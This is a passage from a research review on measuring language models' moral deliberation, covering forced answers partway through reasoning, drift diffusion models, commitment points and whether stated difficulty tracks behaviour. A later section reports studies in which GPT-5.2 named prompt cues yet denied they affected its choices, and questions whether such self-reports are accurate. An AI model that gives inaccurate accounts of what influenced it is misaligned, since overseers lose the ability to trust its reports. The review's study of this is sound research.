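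The reasoning after the boundary often contained hedges and re-checking, even though the answer no longer changed. To test whether this later text mattered, the researchers altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition math problems. Altering 20% of the numbers before the boundary left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for numbers after it. When they altered half the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively. The later text clearly matters less, but altering half its numbers still changed the answer in 28% of runs, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that this text has almost no influence.

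The reasoning before the boundary looks more like real deliberation. When GPT-OSS-20B confidently favored another answer before reaching its final one, its reasoning averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 when it went straight to the final answer. Long reasoning can therefore be a sign that the model considered more than one answer.

Backtracking in the text is an imperfect guide to when a model changes its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracked the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B by making them answer before they finished reasoning and by using probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost only in responses where the probes detected a large shift between answers, but the results were inconsistent on whether they occurred at the same moment as the shift. A response with many second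 thoughts probably involved real uncertainty at some point, even if a particular "wait" came after the answer had settled.

Boppana and colleagues also found that how early the model settles on an answer depends on the question's difficulty. On questions that mostly require recall, the model was already accurate when forced to answer at the start of its reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, its forced answers started near chance and improved gradually. Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions. So reasoning after the decision makes up a larger share of the total on easy questions. This would weaken the link between length and difficulty, so reasoning after the decision can't explain that link.

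All three studies used tasks with right answers or clearly defined outputs. Scalena and colleagues also left out cases that the model answered correctly without reasoning, which removed many decisions that were settled from the start. A model might settle moral choices differently, since it doesn't have to calculate anything or find a missing fact before it can answer.

The evidence on moral choices is limited. Switching reasoning on changed only 1% to 9% of verdicts, which suggests that models often have an answer before they reason. But all five models agreed on 79 of those 100 scenarios without reasoning, so many were probably easy. *Principled Under Pressure* found that when a model was forced to answer, reasoning about what was at stake moved its choice toward its own moral judgment more than unrelated text of the same length did. In OLMo-3, just naming the relevant norm produced about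 a third of the effect. The content of the reasoning can therefore change a moral choice, even when the reasoning is cut short.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* looked for early commitment in the model's text. Its coding prompt defines this as a verdict in the first third of the analysis, excluding any opening summary of the story, before the model has examined the other side. This method detects only stated commitments, while forcing the model to answer could also reveal unstated ones.

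### Splitting the reasoning in two

Forced answers make it possible to split reasoning length into the part before commitment and the part after it. Suppose a model writes 900 tokens about the friend's secret and then recommends telling. Interrupting it at several points gives these made-up results:

| Reasoning tokens so far | Probability of "tell" when forced to answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 |
| 120 | 0.60 |
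| 260 | 0.42 |
| 410 | 0.65 |
| 520 | 0.90 |
| 900 | 0.97 |

The preferred answer changes for the last time at 410 tokens, so Datta and colleagues' rule gives 410 tokens before commitment and 490 after. The largest jump in confidence comes at 520 tokens, so Scalena and colleagues' rule gives 520 tokens before and 380 after. For close dilemmas, a probability threshold is safer than the last change because a slight preference doesn't count as a decision. One option is to place commitment at the point after which the final answer's probability stays at 0.9 or higher, which here is also 520 tokens.

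For each dilemma, a researcher can then do the following:

1. Generate about 20 pieces of reasoning with the same prompt and settings, and a budget that few of them reach.
2. Force an answer after each sentence, with the options in both orders, and average the log-odds.
3. Record the number of tokens before and after commitment, and how often the preferred answer changes.
4. Compare each part with the model's stated difficulty, collected in separate conversations.

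If length is a sign of conflict, models should reason longer before committing to a choice in close dilemmas, and stated difficulty should rise with that length. If stated difficulty rises only with the length of reasoning after commitment, both may come from a habit of elaborating on anything that looks like a dilemma. In some runs, the reasoning may end before the model reaches the threshold for commitment. These runs belong in the analysis because a choice that stays open until the end is a likely sign of conflict.

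Scalena and colleagues point out that forcing an answer also pushes the model to commit when it might have continued to deliberate, so the result shows what the model would choose if stopped, not whether it had finished deciding. The method requires access to the full reasoning and the ability to cut it off. For closed models that provide only a summary, researchers can still compare the choice probability with reasoning on and off, but they can't tell how much of the reasoning came before the decision.

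## What evidence-accumulation models add

Long reasoning about the friend's secret has at least two possible explanations. The reasons for keeping it and for telling may be closely matched, or the language model may need a lot of evidence before it settles on either. Neither the margin nor the reasoning length can distinguish these explanations on its own. The drift diffusion model, a standard account of quick two-option choices in people, can distinguish them because it derives both choice and time from a single process. *Divide-and-conquer* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 10,000 academic works that mention the drift diffusion model in the title or abstract.

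### Choice and time from one process

Suppose a person is deciding whether to keep the secret. The drift diffusion model tracks one number, x, which is the balance of evidence so far. It starts at zero, rises with evidence for keeping the secret and falls with evidence for telling. Over a short time dt, it changes by

dx = v dt + dW

The drift rate v is the average speed at which evidence builds toward keeping the secret, and dW is a random change with mean zero and variance dt. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) sets the thresholds at +a and −a. The person keeps the secret if x reaches +a first and tells if it reaches −a first. Wu and colleagues set the thresholds at 0 and a, so their a is twice as large for the same amount of caution.

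The full model also has a starting point, which may be closer to one threshold, and a non-decision time for such things as reading the question and pressing a button. If the starting point is midway between the thresholds, then

P = 1/(1 + e^(−2av))  and  mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av)

where P is the probability of keeping the secret, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 toward 1.

The first formula follows from the average of e^(−2vx), which stays at 1 throughout the process because the effects of the drift and the random changes cancel. At the end, e^(−2vx) is e^(−2av) with probability P and e^(2av) with probability 1 − P. Setting the average of these values to 1 and solving for P gives the formula. The second formula follows from the average of x, which grows by v per unit of time, so its final value is v times the mean decision time. That value is also aP − a(1 − P), which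 equals a · tanh(av), and dividing by v gives the mean decision time.

| Threshold a | Drift rate v | P | Margin | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.98 | 4 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 2 | 3.05 |

With the threshold at 1, a higher drift rate makes choices both more consistent and faster. The last row has half the drift rate of the second row and twice the threshold, so the choice probability is the same but the decision takes four times as long. A researcher who saw only the choices could not tell these two cases apart, because the margin, 2a|v|, depends only on the product of the threshold (a) and the drift rate (v).

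The threshold and drift rate can both be calculated from the margin and the mean decision time. If m is the margin and T the mean decision time, the threshold a satisfies a² = mT / (2 tanh(m/2)), and the drift rate is m/(2a). For example, a margin of 2 and a time of 3.05 give a threshold of 2 and a drift rate of 0.5. A small margin with a moderate time therefore indicates closely matched options, while a large margin with a long time indicates caution.

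In Collins and colleagues' experiment, most language models reasoned less and made more lopsided choices when the stakes were high. A higher drift rate would produce both changes, whereas more caution would lengthen the reasoning.

The formulas also suggest that, if the drift diffusion model applies to language models, reasoning length could be used to rank settled choices that can't be ranked by counting repeated answers. At a fixed threshold, the mean decision time falls by about half between margins of 5 and 10, a range in which even 100 repeated answers would usually be unanimous. The mean time is almost the same for margins of 0 and 0.4, so length can't be used to rank choices that are all close.

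The formulas don't separate conflict from indifference either, since a serious dilemma and a trivial one can both have a drift rate of zero. Strong reasons might produce larger random swings, but those would reach a threshold sooner. When the drift rate is zero, doubling the variance of the noise halves the mean decision time. The serious dilemma would then take less time than the trivial one, unless the person also became more cautious.

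### Moral choices against the clock

The drift diffusion model fits some of people's moral judgments well. Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, had 53 students rate 73 pictures, first for how severe a moral violation each showed and then for how much of a frame it covered. The students later saw pairs of these pictures and had three seconds to choose the worse violation on some trials and the larger picture on others.

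The experimenters chose pairs whose moral ratings differed by 28, 20, 12 or 4 points out of 100, and they defined conflict as 100 minus the difference. They compared four versions of the drift diffusion model. The drift rate either stayed the same for every pair or grew with the difference in ratings, and the threshold either stayed constant or fell over time. The version with a constant threshold and a drift rate proportional to the difference fitted best for both kinds of choice. In that version, evidence builds seven times faster for a difference of 28 points than for one of 4.

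Students who were cautious in the moral choices also tended to be cautious in judging picture size, with a correlation of 0.54 between the two thresholds. Yet moral and perceptual conflict were associated with activity in different brain regions. The same equations can therefore describe different underlying processes, so a good fit to a language model's choices would not show that it deliberates as people do.

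Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, gave students 20 moral dilemmas in which harming a few people would benefit many. Picking the worse of two pictured wrongs poses no such dilemma, since the student doesn't have to commit either. They classed a dilemma as high-conflict if decisions were slow and answers were divided. In one high-conflict case, a runaway train will kill five workers unless the participant diverts it toward their own terminally ill child. Students took 7.4 seconds on average, and 52% approved of diverting it. On a dilemma about a transplant, they took 2.8 seconds, and only 5% approved.

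We can't use a definition based on both speed and agreement to test whether they go together, but we can use the published averages. Across the 20 dilemmas, decision time correlates at −0.73 with distance from an even split, so people were generally slower when opinion was more divided. However, a lifeboat dilemma and a donation dilemma both had 67% approval, and people took 3.7 seconds on the first and 7.6 on the second. Different levels of caution could explain this gap. It could also arise if people disagreed about the lifeboat dilemma but were each quite sure, which would make their answers divided but fast.

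Decision times were also less reproducible than choices. For the 18 dilemmas that an earlier study had used, approval rates in the two samples correlated at 0.95, but decision times correlated at only 0.47. In the earlier study, the donation dilemma had taken 4.8 seconds, and responses had split nearly the same way.

The type of moral rule at stake poorly predicted which dilemmas students decided slowly. A prominent theory predicts the most conflict when someone must use physical force to harm a person intentionally for the greater good, but students decided such cases in 4.3 seconds on average, compared with 6.2 seconds for cases with neither physical force nor intentional harm. Researchers who want close dilemmas therefore have to measure closeness rather than infer it from the duties involved.

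Cummins and Cummins also limited response time in their second experiment, in which 65 students gave one answer within six seconds and another with no limit. Extra time significantly increased support for the sacrifice only in the high-conflict dilemmas. Psychologists usually represent time pressure as a lower threshold, but with an unbiased start, a lower threshold can only move the choice probability toward 0.5, whichever option the evidence favors.

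A starting point closer to refusing the sacrifice would explain the shift. At a drift rate of zero, the probability of approving is (a + x₀)/(2a), where a is the threshold and x₀ is the starting point. With x₀ = −0.2, a threshold of 1 gives 40% approval, while a threshold of 0.5 gives 30%. Considerations in favor of the sacrifice might also come to mind later, which would make the drift rate change over time. Forcing a language model to answer before it reasons could reveal a similar starting bias.

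Emotional content can affect either the drift rate or the threshold. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Emotion-Driven Moral Evaluation*, had 30 students classify 96 Chinese words as moral or immoral. Higher emotional valence raised the drift rate for moral words and lowered the threshold for immoral ones, though the evidence for the second effect was weaker. Both changes shorten decisions, but a higher drift rate makes choices more consistent and a lower threshold makes them less consistent. If anguished wording in a dilemma changed the length of a language model's reasoning, researchers would also need the margin to tell whether the drift rate or the threshold had changed.

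None of this shows how hard the choices felt. Zhu and colleagues calculated conflict from severity ratings that the students gave before choosing. They also collected difficulty ratings, but only for how hard a picture was to understand. They treat confidence in a choice as a separate process and did not study it. A direct test would ask people to rate the difficulty of each choice after making it, then compare cases like the second and fourth rows of the table, which have the same choice probability but very different times. If people rate the slower case harder, their sense of difficulty depends partly on how long they deliberate. If they rate both the same, it depends more on how decisively they choose.

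### From seconds to tokens

Each part of the drift diffusion model has an approximate counterpart in a language model that reasons before answering.

| Drift diffusion model | Nearest measurement in a language model |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of the choice | Log-odds of the final answer across many complete runs |
| Decision time | Reasoning tokens before commitment |
| Non-decision time | Tokens that restate the dilemma or explain a settled answer |
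| Balance of evidence, x | Log-odds of a forced answer partway through the reasoning |
| Starting point | Log-odds of a forced answer before any reasoning |

Datta and colleagues recorded forced answers at successive points. If researchers also record the log-odds of such answers, they can compare the resulting path with the path of x. They can't measure the threshold directly, so they have to infer it from margins and lengths or from where the paths end.

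Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, recorded such paths token by token for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The model answered questions such as whether the sum of four numbers was even, and gave its verdict on the last of five lines. They counted its preference as settled once the log-odds favored the eventual answer by at least 2, a probability of about 0.88, and did not switch afterward. This happened an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared in the text.

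The researchers chose the cutoff of 2, and it may have nothing to do with what makes the language model stop. Zhang and colleagues also edited the model's internal activity to shift the log-odds, but this did not reliably change the answer it then wrote. In the drift diffusion model, x determines the choice, so pushing it toward a threshold should make that option more likely. The forced-answer log-odds may therefore only reflect the process that produces the answer.

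The reasoning text seems to have more influence. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through a small grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When they transplanted part of the reasoning from one decision into another, the forced action followed the transplanted text. Edits to the model's internal activity again had only limited effects.

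Okcu and colleagues also tracked 1,276 decisions through the reasoning. The average probability of the move that GPT-OSS-20B eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through. The rise was nearly the same when they used only the text before the model first named a move as its decision, so the model was not simply repeating a move it had already named.

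The averages can't establish a drift, even though they look like evidence building up. If researchers sort paths by where they end, the average path rises toward that end even when the drift rate is zero. The halfway point is not strong evidence of a threshold either. In a random walk of fixed length between two options, with no drift and no threshold, the last change in which option is ahead falls in the first half of the walk exactly half the time. The grid has four possible moves, so this comparison is only rough. A better test would follow the average log-odds of one option, such as keeping the secret, across all runs regardless of how they end. The slope of that average would estimate the drift rate.

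An average can also look gradual when each path contains one sudden jump, because the jumps come at different times. Scalena and colleagues found such jumps in GPT-OSS-20B on other tasks. The drift diffusion model has only small, continuous changes, so it would describe those paths badly even if it fit the choices and lengths.

### Rereading the same evidence

Accumulation makes most sense when evidence arrives one piece at a time. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) tested 50 people and a range of language models on a game in which each round produces a new piece of evidence. One of four buttons turns red 90% of the time, and the others turn red 50% of the time. After 2 to 15 rounds of pressing buttons, the player has to say which button is different.

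They estimated how much weight each player gave to early and late rounds. Without extended reasoning, many language models gave much more weight to one or the other. Extended reasoning usually brought them closer to equal weighting, which is best in this game. When GPT-5 played 15-round games without extended reasoning, the button it finally chose had an average probability of 52% of being the right one, given the evidence. With extended reasoning, the average was 80%.

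Reasoning also made the final choice depend more sharply on the accumulated evidence, so the same evidence would produce a larger margin with reasoning on. A researcher who compared margins across the two settings might conclude that a dilemma had become less close when only this sharpness had changed.

In one example game, the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B was consistent with these estimates. The evidence favored button C at first and button A from around round 11. With high reasoning effort, the activity moved from a region associated with choosing C to one associated with choosing A, but it stayed near C with low effort. This is promising, but one game can't show how often it happens. The number of rounds was fixed in advance, so the game tests how language models combine evidence, not whether they stop once the evidence reaches a threshold.

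In a dilemma, all the facts are in the prompt from the start. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, studied how language models reason about evidence they already have. Seven open models saw a series of letters, one per message, and had to say which of two target letters had appeared more often (for example, 22 times versus 18 in a series of 40). Without reasoning, the models did about as well as guessing and relied mostly on the last few letters, but when they reasoned, they weighted every position almost equally.

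In the examples that Xue and colleagues inspected, the models went back through the letters and wrote out counts. Reasoning length grew much more with the number of letters than with how close the totals were, even though closeness varied fourfold and the number of letters only threefold. The models went through the whole list, whereas a process that stopped at a threshold would need about the same number of letters from a long list as from a short one with the same proportions.

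That is the right strategy for counting, so the result doesn't mean language models never stop at a threshold. But a dilemma can also resemble a list. If the prompt mentions eight considerations, a language model might discuss all eight even if they clearly favor one option. Researchers can test this by adding pairs of considerations that cancel each other out. If the reasoning gets longer while the choice probability stays the same, the number of considerations affects length independently of how close the choice is.

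The letter task also produced large margins without good evidence. When the models played ten games in one conversation, with feedback but no reasoning, their choices became more decisive, but they gave the correct answer a lower probability. In an unbiased drift diffusion model, raising either the drift rate or the threshold makes answers both more decisive and more accurate. Something else must have made the language models more decisive, such as greater reliance on the most recent letter.

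### Competition across layers

A language model might also accumulate evidence before it writes anything. It produces each token by passing the text through a fixed series of layers. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) converted the state at each layer into token probabilities and followed the log-odds between a right and a wrong answer. They tested 18 text models, mostly on questions where the wrong answer is sometimes tempting, such as whether the capital of Illinois is Springfield or Chicago.

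On questions about capitals that had a tempting wrong answer, OLMo-2 13B favored the wrong answer in its middle layers and the right one later. The much smaller GPT-2 favored the wrong answer throughout, and the much larger Llama-3.1 405B favored the right one throughout. OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 both ended with the right answer, but only OLMo-2 showed signs of competition between the two answers.

Hu and colleagues then tested whether these paths could predict how people handled the same questions, including their response times. Measures taken across the layers often, but not always, improved predictions that already used the final probabilities. Larger models were not consistently better predictors. The result suggests that two choices with the same final margin can differ in how much competition preceded them.

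The study included no moral dilemmas, and its measures depend on knowing which answer is right. For a dilemma, researchers could measure how strongly the middle layers favor the option that the language model finally rejects. This could supplement the margin, but it wouldn't provide a decision time in the drift diffusion model's sense, because every answer passes through the same number of layers, however close the choice is.

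### What would refute the comparison

Tokens are not independent samples of evidence. Each new token a language model writes depends on the text so far, whereas the next random change in the drift diffusion model doesn't depend on the current balance. Once a language model has written that promises matter most, it may continue in that direction for several sentences. A 500-token passage might then contain ten separate considerations, or one elaborated at length. Counting considerations would correspond more closely to time in the drift diffusion model than counting tokens does, though someone has to decide where each consideration begins.

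A language model also learns when to stop reasoning. It stops by generating a particular token, whose probability can depend on the prompt's format or on how long similar reasoning was in training. In Okcu and colleagues' grid, about half the reasoning came after the preferred move had settled. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found the opposite on algorithmic tasks, where models stably committed to the correct answer near the end. Sometimes the models could give the correct answer at the start but then lost it for a while. A process that stops when it first crosses a threshold could not continue past an answer it had already reached.

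Researchers can test directly for a threshold by tracking the probability of the token that ends the reasoning. If this probability rises sharply whenever the forced-answer log-odds reach a certain size, in both close and lopsided dilemmas, the model has something like a threshold. If it rises mainly with the number of tokens written, the length of the reasoning is closer to a habit.

Randomness also has a different source. In the drift diffusion model, noise is part of the deliberation itself, whereas in a language model it comes mostly from sampling, and at temperature zero the path is essentially fixed. Zhang and colleagues used temperature zero for their main results, so those paths can't be used to measure how much repeated deliberation would vary. But researchers can adjust a model's temperature, and they have no such control with people. If a higher temperature acts like more noise,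 it should make choices less consistent and shorten the reasoning before commitment. In the table's second row, doubling the variance of the noise lowers P from 0.88 to 0.73 and the mean time from 0.76 to 0.46.

A full test would use one language model at fixed settings, with many runs for each dilemma in fresh conversations. If the drift diffusion model with a constant threshold and an unbiased start is a good description, then:

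1. The average number of tokens before commitment should fall as the margin grows. At a margin of 4, it should be about half of what it is at a tie.
2. Adding considerations that cancel out should not lengthen the reasoning before commitment.
3. Within one dilemma, runs that end in the less common answer should be as long as the others on average. They can be longer if the drift rate varies between runs, as *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* allows.
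4. A moderately higher temperature should make choices less consistent and the reasoning before commitment shorter.

Margins above about 5 are too large to estimate from repeated answers, so testing the first prediction requires dilemmas with margins between 0 and 4. These may be hard to find for newer language models, whose choices are rarely close. The predicted lengths also leave out non-decision time. If a language model always uses 200 tokens to restate the dilemma, researchers have to subtract them, or the decline in length will look too shallow.

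Davidson found that closely matched posts led to longer reasoning, which agrees in direction with the first prediction. But Grok 4's reasoning was more than ten times as long for one type of close pair as for an easy one, which is hard to explain. If the threshold is constant, the margin on the easy pair must be about 20 or more, and a margin of 20 means a probability of about two in a billion for the other answer. Alternatively, Grok 4 may have used a shortcut for the easy pairs and deliberated only about the close ones.

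These comparisons test the drift diffusion model only if the threshold stays constant across dilemmas. If researchers can choose a new threshold for each dilemma, the model can fit every combination of margin and length. Suppose a language model writes 500 tokens before committing on each of two dilemmas, one with a margin of 0.2 and the other with a margin of 4. The drift diffusion model can fit both results if the threshold is 44% higher for the second dilemma, which would mean that the language model was more cautious about the easier choice.

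The clearest refutation would be to find that, across dilemmas with similar stakes and the same number of considerations, language models reason just as long or longer before committing to a choice as margins grow. Margins would still measure how close the choices are, but researchers could no longer infer from long reasoning that a model was either torn or cautious.

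## Whether stated difficulty follows the behavioral signs

To compare a model's difficulty ratings with its choices, researchers need to test one model on many dilemmas. For each dilemma, they collect a rating in one set of conversations and measure the behavioral signs in another. If the ratings match the behavior, dilemmas the model rates as harder should have smaller margins, more flips and longer reasoning before the model commits to a choice.

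Comparing ranks makes sense because a rating of 8 doesn't mean twice the difficulty of a 4. The comparison also has to be done separately for each model. Suppose one model rates every dilemma 9 and often flips, while another rates every dilemma 5 and never flips. Across the two models, higher ratings go with more flips, yet neither model's ratings distinguish one dilemma from another.

### A worked example

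Here are invented ranks for five dilemmas. A rank of 5 means the highest stated difficulty, the smallest margin or the greatest difficulty for people.

| Dilemma | Stated difficulty | Smallness of margin | Difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a friend's secret that will cost a stranger their savings | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Report a relative's tax fraud | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Tell a grieving parent a painful truth | 3 | 4 | 3 |
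| Miss a friend's party to cover a colleague's shift | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Return a borrowed book late in order to finish it | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a dilemma's two ranks and n is the number of dilemmas. For stated difficulty and small margins, the squared differences add up to 8, so the correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.60.

That looks like decent agreement, but the model may simply know from human writing which dilemmas people call hard. It could repeat those opinions without any access to its own choices. In the example, stated difficulty correlates with human difficulty at 0.90, and small margins correlate with it at 0.70. A partial correlation estimates how much of the link remains at a fixed level of human difficulty:

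(0.60 − 0.90 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.70²)) ≈ −0.10

Nothing remains of the apparent agreement. The ratings follow human opinion, and the margins happen to follow it too.

Five dilemmas are enough to illustrate the calculation but too few to support a conclusion. Two unrelated rankings of five items correlate at 0.60 or more about 18% of the time. Even with 100 dilemmas, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.55.

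Controlling for human difficulty can also hide a real link between the model's margin and its difficulty rating. Evenly balanced reasons in a dilemma may make people hesitate, narrow the model's margin and raise its rating. The control then removes some of what the researcher wants to measure. It is better to include dilemmas on which the model and people differ. Sauter and Schirmer found few close choices in newer models, so dilemmas that divide people but not the model should be easy to find, though ones that only the model finds difficult will be harder to find.

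*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model can't use human opinion to guess its own preferences, because the experimenters generate them at random. They train the model on choices that follow these preferences, without ever stating the preferences in the training text. They then ask the model how much weight it gives to each attribute, and correlate its answers with the weights they infer from its choices. A researcher could test stated difficulty the same way, by instilling random weights on several duties, calculating which dilemmas should be closely balanced, and checking whether the model rates those as hard.

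### Weak measurements and missing variation

A low correlation may only mean that the measurements are poor. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that would recur if researchers measured again. Unreliable measures shrink a correlation according to a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of margins)

With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the multiplier is √0.40, or 0.63, so a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as 0.38. Averaging each rating over four equally good wordings of the question would raise the reliability of the ratings from 0.5 to 0.8, and the same true correlation would appear as 0.48.

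An unreliable control causes the opposite error. Suppose ratings correlate at 0.90, and small margins at 0.70, with how hard people truly find each dilemma. If ratings and small margins have no other connection, they will correlate with each other at 0.63. If a small survey measures human difficulty with a reliability of only 0.5, the partial correlation after controlling for it will be 0.47 instead of zero. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that the model reports on its own choices.

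Ratings that hardly vary also limit the correlation. If a model gives 90% of dilemmas one rating and the other 10% a higher one, the rank correlation between its ratings and the closeness of its choices can't exceed about 0.52, even if the higher ratings all go to the closest choices. This is a realistic problem. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt simply asks for a percentage. That figure is for factual questions, but the small Llama model that Dasdan and colleagues tested gave only 8s and 9s on 15 of 31 trolley problems.

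### What a shared conversation does

It matters a lot whether the report and the behavior come from the same conversation. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions toward a specific behavior, then gave them a task that measured it. The tasks were mostly non-moral and covered risk-taking in a card game, giving in to social pressure, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias.

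When models completed the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation, their reports correlated with their behavior at an average of 0.40 across the first three tasks, about as well as people's intentions predict their behavior. In separate conversations, the correlation for giving in to social pressure fell sharply. The questionnaire itself probably produced part of the agreement within the same conversation, because models tended to adopt whatever policy they evaluated in it.

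The collapse doesn't show that the models' reports were wrong, because how far a model gave in to social pressure under a given setting was not consistent from one conversation to the next. By the reliability formula, behavior that doesn't repeat can't correlate with any report, however accurate. Researchers therefore need to check that a model's choice probability for a dilemma is repeatable before they treat its ratings as inaccurate for failing to predict it.

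The models also differed widely. Even in a shared conversation, the average correlation between stated difficulty and the behavioral signs was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the older model tended to report less difficulty when the signs were stronger. A result from one model can't be assumed to hold for others, even from the same company.

### Evidence from moral choices

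No study appears to have collected difficulty ratings and several behavioral signs for the same moral dilemmas. A few studies have collected some of the necessary data.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* comes closest to testing whether stated difficulty follows the behavioral signs, since it measured hedging, variation across repeated verdicts, and verdict flips on the same Reddit posts. It compared hedging between kinds of edits, using a score that is higher when there is less hedging.

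| Edit to the post | Flip rate | Change in score, per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edits | 7.5% | −0.025 to 0.000 |
| Narrator's self-defense, or cues in the narrator's favor | 10.2% | +0.013 to +0.031 |
| Narrator's self-criticism, or cues against the narrator | 11.4% | −0.014 to −0.046 |
| First-person retelling | 21.3% | +0.048 |
| Third-person retelling | 27.3% | +0.082 |

The retellings flipped the most verdicts but made the wording slightly more assertive, whereas a match would have made it less assertive. This comparison is across kinds of edits, however, and a model could still hedge more on posts where its verdict is unstable. Researchers could settle this with the existing data by correlating each model's hedging on the original posts with its flip rates, using disagreement among the forum's commenters as the measure of human difficulty.

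That control looks important here, because when one reasoning model re-checked its conclusion on a post, the others did too 85% of the time. Since re-checking depends so much on the post, it is not a report of how any particular model is about to choose.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, had four models choose in 472 Chinese-language scenarios and rate their certainty in each choice from 1 to 3. They also repeated the questions, swapped the options and had the models debate each other. ChatGPT and Gemini mostly kept to their choices, while Ernie and ChatGLM changed theirs more often. This difference between models doesn't show whether any one model rated itself less certain in the scenarios where it changed its choice. All four models are also old.

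*Confident but Conflicted* (2026) calculates the entropy of the probabilities a model assigns to seven possible stances at the point where it states its position. Researchers could compare this entropy directly with a difficulty rating.

#### Reports about influence

Models' reports about what influenced a choice are easier to find than their reports about how hard it was. Blandfort and colleagues tested reports of influence in their audit, where short cues moved choice rates by an average of 12 to 18 percentage points. The test covered a moral task about which group of people to save and a non-moral set of questions about social stereotypes. Some cues backfired, moving choices away from the option they favored. After the choice, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, both with reasoning off, whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence the decision and whether it had succeeded.

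In 78% of 5,200 trials from conditions with a significant backfire, the models named the cue and denied that it had any effect. But 5,100 of the 5,200 trials came from GPT-5.2. The other 100 came from DeepSeek, all in one condition, and DeepSeek admitted an effect in 92 of them.

| Model and task | Effect of the cue | Named the cue, denied an effect | Admitted an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, whom to save | Backfired | 83% | 17% |
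| GPT-5.2, stereotypes | Backfired | 75% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2, whom to save | Worked | 69% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2, stereotypes | Worked | 21% | 79% |
| DeepSeek, whom to save | Backfired | 2% | 92% |
| DeepSeek, whom to save | Worked | 35% | 62% |
| DeepSeek, stereotypes | Worked | 47% | 50% |

Blandfort and colleagues interpret the 78% as a lack of insight into the model's own reaction. That conclusion is too strong, because a significant shift across a condition doesn't mean that the cue changed every choice in it. For example, when a user said they would prefer to save the old, GPT-5.2 chose to save the young 70% of the time, up from 57%. The cue could have produced that shift by changing only 13 choices in 100, so a denial could be true for as many as 87 of the 100. In one of the published denials, GPT-5.2 explains that it saved three people rather than two, which it might well have done without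 the cue.

On the stereotype questions, GPT-5.2 admitted an effect in 79% of trials where cues worked but in only 25% where they backfired. An outside observer would judge similarly, attributing choices that match the cue to influence and choices that go against it to resistance. GPT-5.2 may be drawing the same inference from the visible text instead of reporting how it chose. DeepSeek's 92 admissions don't fit this explanation, but they come from a single condition.

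A stronger test would use pairs of options where the model almost always picks one option without the cue and the other with it. If the model denied that the cue influenced its choice on these pairs, the denial would nearly always be false. Researchers could also check whether the model admits the cue's influence more often as the cue's measured effect grows.

#### Predicting one's own choice

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict their own moral choices. They generated 750 ethical dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed most clearly. They estimated each model's choice probability from 10 runs with reasoning, then asked the model to predict, without reasoning, what it would eventually choose. They also collected its immediate answers to the same dilemmas.

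GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its later decision without working through it. But the predictions may have scored better only because they were less extreme. The study measures error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If a model chooses one option in 70% of its reasoned runs, an immediate answer that assigns that option 99% has an error of 0.78, while a guess of 50% has an error of only 0.08. Comparing the predictions with a constant guess of 50% would show whether they contain information about the reasoned choices.

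The study also had models predict one another. Across its four tasks, only one of which involved dilemmas, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.02). This is some evidence of privileged access, since the other models saw the same prompts. It would be stronger evidence about moral choices if the advantage held on the dilemmas alone.

These data nearly allow a comparison of stated difficulty with behavior. Predicting a 55 to 45 split amounts to stating that the choice is close. Researchers could rank the 196 dilemmas by how close each prediction is to an even split, and correlate that ranking with how close the reasoned choices were to one. Ten runs per dilemma is few for this, and the resulting noise would lower the correlation, as the reliability formula describes.

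#### Values in principle and in advice

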